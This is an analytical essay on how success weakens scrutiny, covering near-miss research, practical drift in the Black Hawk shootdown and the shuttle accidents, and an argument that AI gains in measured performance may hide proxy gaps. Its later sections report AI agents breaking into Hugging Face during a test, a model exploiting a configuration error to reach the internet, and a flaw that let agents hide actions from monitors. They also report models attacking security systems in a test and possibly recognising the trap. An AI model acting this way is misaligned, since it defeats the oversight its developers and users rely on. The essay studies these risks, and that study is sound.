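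Feeling safer after an escape can be reasonable. Suppose a homeowner doesn't know whether a hurricane floods her street one time in ten or one time in two, and thinks both equally likely, so she puts the chance of a flood at 30 per cent. After one hurricane leaves the street dry, she should think the lower figure more likely and reduce her estimate for the next hurricane to about 24 per cent. If she had known from long records that the chance was 30 per cent, one dry street should have barely changed her estimate. The experiments are evidence of error to the extent that participants already had good figures for the risk, as they did when both groups had read the same failure data.

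How people respond to a near miss depends partly on how they interpret it. If floodwater stops at a homeowner's doorstep because the wind changed, she has learned that it can get that far. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger and took fewer precautions, while people who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more. The pattern held among people with differing experience of hazards, and in scenarios about evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water.

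On PreventionWeb, a website on disaster risk, the researchers describe this work and call the two kinds of near miss *resilient* and *vulnerable*. In one example, a house escapes a mudslide because of a random pattern of trees. The owner can take this as a sign that the house is in a safe place or that a mudslide can come that way.

Good outcomes may distort judgement partly because people attend to the particular case and neglect the *base rate*, which is how often such events end badly. Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, linked riskier choices after near misses to this neglect. According to the theory he drew on, thinking about an event in concrete detail worsens the neglect by giving the details of the case more weight. An engineer who knows exactly how a part survived its last flight may be especially prone to forget how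 often such parts fail.

Leaders can affect which interpretation people choose. *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, from BYU News, describes a study co-authored by Peter Madsen of anomalies on NASA's unmanned missions between 1989 and 2010. Staff recognized more near misses when leaders stressed the project's importance and emphasized safety more relative to goals such as efficiency. This evidence comes from real missions, but leaders may have talked more about safety when staff were already worried about it.

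A near miss differs from a false pass because the mission did succeed and the record is accurate. But managers may treat one success as proof that the next is likely. A board could therefore verify every figure it receives and still make the same mistake as Dillon and Tinsley's participants.

### Coaches who barely win

Sport provides a test outside the laboratory. A basketball team that wins by one point has usually played about as well as a team that loses by one, so a coach should respond to both games similarly. In *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (2014), the economists Lars Lefgren, Brennan Platt and Joseph Price examined whether coaches do so.

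*The Blame Game*, a co-author's summary in Behavioral Scientist, reports on a study of more than 20,000 NBA basketball games. Coaches were 17 per cent more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. Yet teams that lost by one point and teams that won by one point had almost identical records over the five games before and the five games after, so the narrow loss gave coaches practically no useful information.

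Coaches also changed their strategy more after expected losses, and after losses due to factors beyond their team's control. Opponents' free throws are one such factor, because defenders may not interfere with the shooter. According to Dawn's *Sometimes you win, sometimes you lose* (2014), a coach whose opponents made 80 per cent of their free throws instead of 70 was half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up for the next game. The effect is tiny, but it is hard to explain as a sensible reaction. Lefgren and colleagues had already found, in a 2011 working paper, that professional American football coaches revise their strategy more after losses, even narrow ones.

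Narrow winners seem to make the opposite mistake. Platt told BYU News, the news service of the economists' university, that treating every win alike leads "narrow winners to be complacent". Coaches underreacted most when they barely won a game they should have won easily, which is a bad sign about the team despite the win. The researchers estimated with a model that hasty changes after losses cause about one extra defeat per team per season.

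Some coaches may know that a one-point loss means little, but change the line-up to satisfy owners or fans who don't. Line-up data can't separate a coach's own outcome bias from a sensible response to other people's. For an organization the result may be much the same, since managers who answer to a board will also want to be seen acting after a failure. Changing the line-up is also different from scrutiny, since a coach could study the recordings of a narrow win and a narrow loss with equal care and still leave the winning team alone.

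### Wanting a result to be true

*Motivated scepticism*, the habit of testing unwelcome conclusions harder than welcome ones, bears more directly on scrutiny. The best-known demonstration is Peter Ditto and David Lopez's *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). They told participants that a strip of paper would test their saliva for an enzyme deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Some participants believed that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency.

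Although both groups were looking at the same piece of paper, participants with the bad result took longer to accept that the test was finished and were more likely to test themselves again. They also thought of more irregularities in their recent lives that might have affected the test, and rated it less accurate.

Retesting the bad result may still have been sensible, since most people have good reason to think they are healthy. Suppose 5 per cent of people have the deficiency and the test is wrong 10 per cent of the time. About two in three bad results would then be false, compared with fewer than one in a hundred good ones, so even someone with no preference about the result should check a bad one first. Ditto and Lopez's other experiment is harder to explain this way. Participants had to choose the more intelligent of two students, believing they would then work closely with the one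 they chose. They needed less information to conclude that a dislikeable student was the less intelligent than to conclude that he was the more intelligent. But some may have expected unpleasant people to be less clever, so even this experiment does not fully separate what people want from what they expect.

An experiment on scientific reviewers tested something closer to an organization's routine checks. As Aiyer and colleagues recount, Gwendolyn Emerson and others (2010) sent reviewers invented manuscripts that were identical except that only one reported a positive result. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version for publication, and they caught fewer of the errors that Emerson's team had deliberately put into both. Any reasons a journal has to prefer positive findings would not explain why reviewers missed more errors in them. The reviewers had no stake in the results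 either, so people can check good results less carefully even when they have little to gain from them.

Unequal checking can distort an organization's figures even if nobody cheats. Suppose each of a hospital's 100 clinics treats 85 per cent of its patients on time, but clerical errors raise the reported figure by 8 points at ten clinics and lower it by 8 points at another ten. The errors cancel out, so the average is correct. If managers check and correct the ten low figures but accept the ten high ones, the reported average rises to 85.8 per cent, and all the remaining errors favour the hospital.

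## The case that repeated success loosens safety practice

The experiments on outcome bias dealt with one or two results at a time, but sociologists and accident investigators have studied organizations that went years without a serious accident and then had a disaster. Many argue that those years contributed to the disaster because people gradually stopped using safeguards or heeding warnings, though nobody decided to make the work less safe.

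### How practice separates from procedure

Scott Snook, a US Army officer with a doctorate in organizational behaviour, developed the idea of practical drift in *Friendly Fire* (2000), defining it as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". He distinguished four states of an organization by whether people follow written rules or do what the task seems to need, and by whether units depend closely on one another at the time.

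| State | What guides people | Dependence between units |
|---|---|---|
| Designed | Written rules | Close |
| Engineered | Written rules | Loose |
| Applied | The task at hand | Loose |
| Failed | The task at hand | Close |

*Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams* (Bisbey, 2014) explains how an organization moves through these states. In the designed state, people who write procedures plan for the worst case, in which every unit needs the others. They include too many rules rather than too few, because nobody wants the blame for an accident that a missing rule might have prevented.

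In the engineered state, staff follow all the rules, but on ordinary days they find that the units rarely need each other and that many of the steps achieve nothing they can see. They start to drop steps and find quicker ways to work. The applied state that follows can last for years, because the new habits suit ordinary days and each day without an incident strengthens them. The organization enters the failed state when something unusual happens and the units need each other again. The people in each unit know that they no longer follow the written procedure, but they assume that everyone else does.

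### The Black Hawk shootdown

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies kept Iraqi aircraft out of northern Iraq to protect Kurdish refugees. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters patrolling this no-fly zone shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. Snook built his theory on this case.

The designed state had several layers of protection. Fighters had to sweep the zone before any other allied aircraft entered. Controllers aboard an AWACS, a large radar plane, tracked all allied flights, with one controller handling aircraft on their way to the zone and another handling those inside it. A fighter pilot who met an unidentified aircraft had to report it to a senior officer aboard the AWACS, who could call off an attack. Commanders wrote the rules to slow down any confrontation.

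In the engineered state, much of this seemed unnecessary for helicopters, which usually flew only to Zakhu, a town just inside the zone, and stayed near the border. Passing them from one controller to the other and back took effort and seemed to achieve little.

In practice, the AWACS crews left the helicopters with the first controller for the whole trip. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, judged that this habit probably developed because it was more efficient. Inside the zone, the Army pilots kept using the radio frequency and identification code meant for flights outside it. Commanders let them fly to Zakhu before the fighter sweep, but nobody told the fighter pilots about this exception.

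These arrangements continued for three years without an accident. Commanders knew that practice in the zone might drift from training, so they sent instructors on each new AWACS crew's first flight to explain how people really did things there. On the day of the shootdown, a new crew was making its first flight, but one instructor was taking a break in the galley and the other had gone to the back to read and nap.

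That morning the helicopters flew on from Zakhu towards Irbil, a city deep in the zone. The pilots radioed their destination using a code name. The controller did not recognize the name or look it up, and he assumed they were staying near the border. When the helicopters flew behind mountains, their radar signal faded and the symbol marking them as helicopters disappeared from the AWACS screens.

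Then the F-15s arrived to sweep the zone, and their pilots believed that no friendly aircraft could be there yet. They picked up something low and slow on radar and asked the AWACS crew about it. A controller first said he had no contacts there. After a second call he said he had some, but he did not mention helicopters. Electronic queries brought no reliable reply. According to *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, each pilot made a single pass at a speed and distance from which he was unlikely to see the helicopters' markings. The lead pilot identified them as Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq flew, and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "tally two", meaning that he saw two helicopters, and the lead pilot took this as agreement. They fired without consulting the senior officer.

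By then the units depended closely on each other, which makes this the failed state. The fighter pilots relied on the AWACS crew to know about any friendly aircraft, and the senior officer aboard the AWACS expected the pilots to ask him before attacking.

Before the shootdown, commanders had evidence of trouble as well as a clean record. Helicopter pilots had complained six months earlier that fighters were locking their radar onto them too often. In the week before the shootdown, officers held a safety meeting about F-15 pilots' close calls. That same week, after some F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order to break off an interception, a commander reminded pilots to report to the senior officer. These steps were not enough. The three good years may have made the evidence seem less serious, as near misses did for Dillon and Tinsley's participants, but the documents don't establish this.

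### The O-rings on the space shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber O-rings to seal it, the second as a backup for the first, and the cold that morning had stiffened them.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident concentrated on managers who had overruled worried engineers the night before. The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first expected to find rule-breaking too. Vaughan (2015), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, which first appeared in 1996, instead traced how the engineers and managers responsible for the boosters had accepted O-ring damage over several years:

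- **November 1981.** On the shuttle's second flight, hot gas eroded an O-ring, although the design allowed for no erosion. Engineers blamed the putty that shielded the ring, changed it, and flew again.
- **February 1984.** Erosion reappeared on the tenth flight. Engineers had tests and calculations to show that a ring would still seal with deeper damage than this, so they judged the erosion acceptable.
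- **January 1985.** NASA launched with the joints at 53°F, the coldest yet. Gas got past the first ring in two joints, but the crew came home safely.
- **April 1985.** In another joint the first ring never sealed, and gas damaged the backup as well. NASA then placed a formal constraint on launches, which a manager waived for each flight that followed.

The shuttle missions before the Challenger accident succeeded, but the booster joint was failing its original requirement, and each safe return made a little more damage seem normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her as writing that both the engineers' analysis of the damage and the success of later missions convinced them that it was safe to fly.

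A safe return was some evidence that the boosters were safe, though much weaker than it may have felt. If the boosters had been bad enough to destroy the shuttle on one flight in 25, there would still have been a 38 per cent chance of 24 safe flights in a row, the number that preceded the Challenger disaster.

The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, and forecasters expected a temperature more than 20 degrees lower. Geraghty's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* describes this firm limit softening that evening into a remark that lower temperatures were "in the direction of badness". NASA managers asked for proof, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice.

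Part of the trouble was that people looked for a link between temperature and damage only in the seven flights on which rings in the main joints had been damaged. Those flights took place at 53°F to 75°F and showed no clear pattern. They left out the 16 flights without damage, all at 66°F or above. Of all 23 flights, the four below 65°F all had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. Cherry's *Challenger* uses the case to teach students what can happen when people judge a trend from only part of the data. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, whose work Cherry reprints, estimated in 1989 that a launch at 31°F carried at least a 13 per cent chance of a catastrophic joint failure, compared with 2 per cent at 60°F.

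This mistake complicates the case for checking failures first. NASA and Thiokol had studied the damaged rings closely, but nobody could see how the flights with ring damage differed without also looking at the flights that went well.

### Foam on Columbia

In January 2003, insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and punctured the shuttle's left wing. The shuttle broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing all seven crew members. Design requirements prohibited foam from hitting the shuttle, but foam had been coming off the tank for two decades, and NASA had come to treat it mainly as a repair job between flights. Two missions earlier, foam from the same part of the tank had struck a booster, and managers had let flights continue.

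Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) write in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that every attempt to fix the foam had failed, and they describe strong pressure to keep to the launch schedule. Before the accident, NASA gave shuttle employees screensavers counting down to a launch that would largely complete the International Space Station.

The official Columbia investigators concluded that NASA had normalized the foam strikes much as it had normalized O-ring damage. The two findings are not independent, because the investigators already knew the pattern when they began. Vaughan advised them, and partly at her urging they gave social causes as much weight as technical ones.

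Snook's and Vaughan's theories imply different checks, though they can sound alike. An auditor who compared the F-15 pilots' conduct with the rulebook could have seen that they did not always report unknown aircraft to the senior officer. The same check at NASA in 1985 would have found completed reviews and properly signed waivers, because the engineers largely followed procedure while their idea of acceptable damage changed. To notice that change, the auditor would have had to ask what the joint was originally supposed to do.

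### Why practice tends to move towards danger

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained why changes to people's routines might mostly make work more dangerous. He described work as having three limits. The organization goes bankrupt if costs are too high, staff can't cope if the workload is too heavy, and there is an accident if precautions are too few. Managers push work away from the first limit and staff push it away from the second, and both pushes tend to move it towards an accident. People notice expense and tiredness every day, but they usually can't see how close they are to an accident until they have one.

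Several layers of protection can make looser safety practice harder to notice. Suppose a hospital pharmacy receives 20 wrong prescriptions a year, and three people independently check every prescription, each catching nine errors in ten. A wrong prescription then gets through about once in 50 years. If one of the three stops checking, one gets through about every five years. The risk is ten times higher, but in about four years out of five no error gets through to reveal it, and the pharmacy saves one person's checking time every day.

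*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation of Rasmussen's account, in which pressure to improve performance pushed the organization towards the safety limit. The result is evidence that his account is coherent, but not that real organizations behave this way, because the modellers built his assumptions into the simulation.

In Rasmussen's account, success matters only because nothing bad happens to stop the movement. Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, gave it a more active part, arguing that repeated success changes what people believe about the chance of future success. Engineers and managers, whose goals partly differ, then *fine-tune* the system, adjusting it based on experience. Each adjustment makes failure a little more likely, and they keep going until something breaks.

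For example, suppose an operation fails once in 1,000 runs. After every 50 runs without a failure, managers remove a safeguard, which doubles the risk. After 150 clean runs they have removed three safeguards, and the operation now fails eight times in 1,000. They had a 70 per cent chance of getting that far without a failure, compared with 86 per cent if they had kept every safeguard, so a clean record is very weak evidence that an organization has kept its safeguards. Over the next 50 runs, they have about a one in three chance of a failure, compared with one in twenty with every safeguard in place.

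If Starbuck and Milliken are right, teaching managers how little a clean record proves should make them less likely to cut safeguards. But if the pressure comes mainly from cost and workload, managers who understand this may still cut them because they need the money or the staff.

### The problem of hindsight

Most of the evidence for these theories comes from accidents. Bisbey, who is sympathetic to the idea of practical drift, wrote that researchers had gathered all their information about it after something went wrong, and that there was little direct research on it. Writers have since applied the idea to other disasters, including the Texas City refinery explosion and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. More accident cases don't solve the problem, because researchers need to know how common drift is where nothing goes wrong.

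Suppose nine in ten organizations have drifted from their written procedures. Investigators will find drift in about 90 per cent of accidents if it is harmless, and in about 96 per cent if it triples the risk. A handful of accident reports is too few to distinguish these cases. Researchers would have to compare the accident rates of organizations that have drifted with those of organizations that have not, including organizations that have had no accidents.

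Nine in ten may not be a high figure. Rasmussen held that people never follow rules to the letter, so investigators can nearly always find somebody who broke one. He thought investigators largely created "human error" by comparing what people did with an ideal description of the task. One official counted more than 130 mistakes that contributed to the Black Hawk shootdown, but it is hard to know whether that is a lot without a similar search through a week when nobody died.

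The same objection applies to the shuttle. According to Dulac and colleagues, the shuttle had a little over 4,000 critical components, and at any time NASA had more than 3,000 waivers that allowed flight despite potential problems it had not fully resolved. They point out that NASA could not have waited to understand everything before flying. Of the many problems NASA accepted, people now study the two that killed crews.

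Vaughan's evidence is less vulnerable to hindsight than most. She worked from documents that engineers wrote before the accident, which record the limits of acceptable damage widening from one flight to the next. She studied the O-rings because of the accident, but hindsight can't have created that record. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, also warned before the accident, in a July 1985 memo, that a joint failure could cost lives. Still, we can't infer from the record of one component how often organizations accept a warning sign and turn out to be right.

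Some departures from procedure make work safer. The official schedule that went to the fighter squadrons in northern Iraq gave almost no detail about helicopter flights. F-16 pilots sometimes flew low enough to collide with a helicopter, so staff in their squadrons asked for the details, collected them by hand and briefed the pilots every day, though no procedure required it. The F-15 squadron across the street did not do this, because its pilots rarely flew low. After the shootdown, the military made the F-16 squadrons' workaround official by putting Black Hawk flight times on the daily schedule.

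Snook was aware of this side of drift. One of the headings in his closing chapter reads "On Practical Drift: Or Is It Sailing?"

### Leveson's reading of the same accident

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. In her approach, each level of an organization has to enforce limits on the level below, and it needs accurate feedback to know whether those limits still hold. Accidents happen when the limits are missing or unenforced. Leveson and colleagues applied this approach to the shootdown and agreed with Snook that local habits had moved away from the written plan. But they concluded that the more important failure was higher up, where nobody checked whether those habits were still safe.

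Leveson and colleagues also questioned some of Snook's explanations. He attributed the failure to pass the helicopters from one AWACS controller to the other partly to a broken computer terminal, which had forced the two controllers to sit apart. They replied that crews normally didn't pass helicopters over even when the controllers sat side by side. No one had written a procedure for handing over helicopters, so on this point the crews had no rule to drift from and had adapted the rules for other aircraft as best they could.

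The Army pilots' radio frequency seems to have been a decision, though it too looks like drift. In her book *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson cites testimony by the operation's commander that he had heard the arrangement described as a safety measure, because the Black Hawks lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. The fighter pilots had a list of aircraft for which they should switch off the anti-jamming mode, but it omitted the Black Hawks. So even on the right frequency, the two sets of pilots could not have talked to each other. Leveson notes that the official accident report, GAO and Snook all leave out this exception.

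The use of the wrong identification code has a similar explanation. For at least two years, the Air Force had been sending out two versions of the daily flight orders. Only the version for its own squadrons told pilots to change codes on entering the no-fly zone. The Army helicopter pilots received the other version and used the wrong code because they followed it.

Leveson calls this *asynchronous evolution*, in which one part of a system changes but the parts that depend on it do not. In 1991, for example, commanders abolished the post that coordinated the Army and Air Force sides of the operation and gave its duties to nobody else. In this account, no one needs to have grown careless, so the shootdown is weaker evidence that success loosens people's habits than it first appears. Leveson does think, though, that three years without an accident helped to hide the problems.

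Because of his experience, the commander also missed them. He often rode in the Black Hawks as a passenger, and it seemed obvious to him that the AWACS crews were following the flights. He also flew F-16s, and when he saw helicopter times at the F-16 briefings, he assumed that every squadron received them. The F-16 staff's workaround made their flights safer but misled him about the other squadrons' flights.

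Leveson and colleagues argue that he needed formal feedback and audits instead of his own impressions. Some of the faults would have been easy to find. At any time in those two years, someone could have compared the two versions of the daily orders and seen that the codes did not match.

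## The argument that improving AI performance will escape scrutiny

Some of the people who did the work warned of danger before the Black Hawk shootdown and the Challenger accident. Their warnings did not prevent the accidents, but they gave managers information beyond the record of safe flights. Some writers on AI safety expect organizations to lose such people as software takes over their work and makes the record look better.

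Combined with the research on how organizations direct their attention, this worry becomes an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Organizations check what goes badly and leave alone the functions whose numbers look good.
2. AI improves the numbers that managers watch, such as cost, speed and customer satisfaction.
3. The harder an organization optimizes those numbers, the wider the proxy gap becomes.
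4. AI replaces the people who would have noticed the gap by other means.
5. So the functions that managers check least are the ones that have departed furthest from their purpose.

Premises 2 and 4 are mostly forecasts, but later sections can test the others. The next section examines whether good numbers have led organizations to relax oversight (premise 1), and the one after examines whether metrics mislead most where they look best (premise 3). Two more sections test premise 1 on AI itself, covering how carefully people review AI work and which test results AI developers audit. The last covers what happens when organizations check successes as closely as failures, which would make premise 1 false.

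### Where the premises come from

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave an early version of premise 3 in *What failure looks like* (2019). He contrasted goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime, with the harder goals behind them, such as preventing crime. Machine learning can try a huge number of strategies and keep whichever scores best, so he expected it to help much more with goals that are easy to measure. He predicted that a police force using it to reduce complaints would eventually do so by hiding its failures and discouraging people from complaining. Christiano thought people would fix such problems for a while by improving the measures, until the systems became too complex for them to keep up.

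Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) raise a similar worry about whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems have always needed people to do the work. Workers can strike, officials can refuse an order, and a government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive. If AI did most of the work, these pressures would weaken, and firms that kept strict human oversight would probably lose business to firms that gave it up. The economy might still appear to be "thriving by traditional metrics" while people lost their influence over it.

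This supports premises 2 and 4. It also supports part of premise 3, since Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people do. But they don't claim that organizations audit only their failures, so premise 1 is an addition to their argument. They attribute the lack of a response mainly to competition and to the lack of "external reference points" for judging how well a society serves its members. Premise 1 implies that managers would not check a function that seemed to be working well, even if they had a good way to judge it.

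The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe also doesn't need a proxy gap in any single function, because each AI system could do exactly what its owner asked. If an AI tax office collected the right amount from everyone, mostly from AI companies, the government might lose its reason to listen to voters, yet auditors at the tax office would find nothing wrong. The argument about scrutiny is therefore narrower and easier to test, and showing it to be wrong wouldn't refute theirs.

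*Gradual disempowerment*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes how handing decisions to AI might spread. In its scenario, a financial firm's AI outperforms human traders, and politicians win elections with AI advisers. Their success leads competitors to copy them. Later, a company's share price may collapse after its board overrules its AI, because the AI's strategy really was better. People might see signs only after that that the systems are pursuing "proxies of success" that don't match what is good for people. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely any of this is.

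*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) comes closest to premise 1. It argues that decision-makers focus on conspicuous minor problems and neglect serious ones that are harder to notice, while institutions come to treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck. Problems that are hard to notice are not quite the same as problems hidden by good performance figures, but good figures do tend to make problems harder to notice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that each decision to rely on a system that appears more reliable could be reasonable, even if together these decisions weakened the institutions through which people object.

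### A claims department over three years

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims for household damage each year, of which 9,000 are valid. The claims department exists to pay those and refuse the other 1,000. Managers watch the cost of handling a claim and the share of customers answering a survey who say they are satisfied. They don't see the last column of this table:

| | Cost per claim | Satisfied customers in survey | Valid claims refused |
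|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | £120 | 77% | 300 |
| Year 1 of AI | £95 | 81% | 200 |
| Year 2 | £70 | 84% | 500 |
| Year 3 | £50 | 87% | 900 |

In the first year the AI handles only simple claims, such as broken windows. It answers within minutes and misreads policies less often than the staff did, so the service is better.

In the second year the software handles every claim, and each month engineers keep the version that scores best on cost and satisfaction. Sending a surveyor to look at a damp wall is expensive, while refusing the claim costs almost nothing. Versions that refuse doubtful claims without a visit therefore score better, and the engineers keep them, although nobody wanted the software to refuse valid claims. The refusal letters are prompt and polite, and cite a clause about gradual wear.

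The satisfaction score rises because few refused customers answer the survey. Suppose 30 per cent of paid customers reply, but only 10 per cent of refused ones. The paid customers get their money sooner each year, and the share of them who are satisfied rises from 80 to 92 per cent. Among refused customers it stays at 20 per cent. In the third year the insurer gets 2,430 replies from paid customers and only 190 from refused ones, so the refusals barely affect the score.

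By then the insurer has dismissed most of its assessors. An assessor visiting a house after a storm might have learned that a colleague had refused the same damage next door. The insurer's audit team spends the year auditing the motor department, where people still handle the claims and costs have risen by 8 per cent.

There is some evidence that people's approval can diverge from their interests in this way. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, hand over their moral judgements, or act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But among conversations that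 users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude wrote for them.

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm, and they acknowledged that many people may simply like to defer. Two of them, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the study is not an independent test of that paper's argument.

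### How much of the improvement is real

Most of the improvement AI brings to an organization's numbers may be real, as it was in the insurer's first year. If so, the conclusion doesn't follow, even if the proxy gap widens. Suppose a clinic treats 80 of every 100 patients on time and reports 80. With AI scheduling, it treats 90 on time and reports 95. Its proxy gap has grown from zero to 5 points, but 10 more patients per 100 get prompt treatment. For the clinic to depart from its purpose, the false part of the gain would have to grow while the real part shrank.

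Christiano accepted that people really would get richer for a while. His claim is about what happens if optimization continues after the easy real gains have run out, as it did in the insurer's second year. This makes the argument harder to refute, because a proponent can answer any evidence of real gains by saying that the easy ones have not run out yet. A fair test would have to show how the gap changes as optimization increases.

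*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* doubts that people would put up with such results. In the late 1940s George Dantzig, a mathematician working for the US military, invented a fast method for finding the best solution to problems with many constraints. He used it to plan his diet, and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list, and the next plan included 200 stock cubes a day. After several more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet.

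But Dantzig knew what food was, and he would have had to drink the vinegar himself. The insurer's managers don't live with the damp walls, and each refusal letter looks sensible on its own. People do reject absurd results when they can see them, so the argument depends heavily on premise 4.

### Who would still notice

Premise 4 covers the staff but not the customers. In the third year, 900 households with valid claims have received no money. Some of them will complain to a regulator, go to court or talk to a journalist, and the dismissed assessors may talk too.

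Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a general version of this objection. He argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment, including Kulveit and colleagues', contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, they leave out conflict, organized resistance and how people interpret what is happening to them, any of which could slow or reverse the process.

Jedlička's objection is not entirely fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss whether governments could restrain an automated economy. They argue that a state that protected people by distributing AI profits would gain power over them and stop depending on their taxes. They also expect AI-run security forces to make protest less effective. The objection is stronger for the earlier years, when people still have votes and jobs. In Scotland, journalists and members of parliament did get waiting lists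 scrutinized more closely, but by then boards had been using the system for several years.

### Logs and the cost of checking

AI systems can also make checking easier, because they can keep a record of every decision. If an assessor picked 20 of the third year's refusals at random and visited the houses, she would expect to find about nine valid claims, and the work might take her two weeks. The economic case for checking failures before successes assumes that audits are scarce, so it is weaker when an audit takes so little work.

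The insurer would still have to decide to look, and it has no reason in its numbers to do so. The logs would not be enough either, because if nobody inspected the damp wall, the file can't show whether the claim was valid, and the insurer has dismissed most of the people who could tell.

Automated checking also costs money. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company monitors its models during training and testing. Detectors run continuously and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. A company under pressure to cut costs might well reduce such monitoring after a year in which it found little.

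A capable AI system might also be able to avoid monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that its AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

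### When better performance brings more oversight

AI companies provide a counterexample to premise 1. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets levels of dangerous capability and calls for stronger safeguards as models reach them. A model can reach the Critical level in hacking by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that its unreleased model Astra had done so well in tests that the company could not rule out this level. It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

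An improvement in performance led to more oversight of OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the model's Critical rating on 1 September. The company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It released the model on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

OpenAI also checked whether one of Astra's good scores was real. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Such a score can mean the model saw the test material in training, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra still did much better than OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

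People who accept premise 1 can reply that a high hacking score is bad news. OpenAI had decided years earlier to treat such a score as a warning, whereas the insurer has no rule requiring an audit when a satisfaction score exceeds 85 per cent. Thresholds like OpenAI's work for dangers that somebody has foreseen and can measure, but they don't make anyone check a good result that nobody is worried about.

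Astra's safety scores were good results of that kind. OpenAI ran a simulated hacking test that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the assigned task. With its usual safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. A model that had recognized the trap would get the same perfect score. In its post of 1 September, OpenAI described a new test to confirm Astra's perfect hacking score but none to confirm this safety score, though it left further details of its safety testing for a later document.

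### What triggered the pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. Astra was not involved. OpenAI held back work on its models several times over the next three months:

| OpenAI paused | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| Research runs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, in July | The Hugging Face break-in |
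| Training by trial and reward on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned run of this kind, until 28 August | The break-in and the early evidence about Astra's hacking ability |
| Work on Astra that did not meet the new security requirements, from 7 August | Astra's test results |
| Training of its most capable models, until 1 October | A research model's use of a configuration error to get limited internet access in September |

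Incidents alone prompted two of these pauses and contributed to a third, as we would expect under result-triggered oversight. Astra's test results alone prompted the fourth, which is evidence against a strict version of premise 1. But that pause came within weeks of the break-in, and OpenAI might have reacted less strongly to the same scores if there had been no recent incident. In June 2025, when its models were approaching a threshold for biological risk, the company strengthened safeguards and expanded testing without any such incident, but it did not list a pause among its steps. This evidence comes largely from OpenAI's own explanations, and a company would rather appear to have acted on foresight than in response to an embarrassment.

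The break-in also led OpenAI to check work that had not caused any alarm. Its monitoring had focused on the activity it thought riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. OpenAI widened the monitoring and began a broad review of what its models had been doing. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI had since told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. If much of that activity took place before July, OpenAI had missed it until the break-in prompted the review.

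Christiano had foreseen a problem with relying on incidents in this way. He thought that people might not respond to the risk until they had a clear warning, and that if they were good at fixing small failures early, they might never have a medium-sized failure.

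## Have good numbers led organizations to relax oversight?

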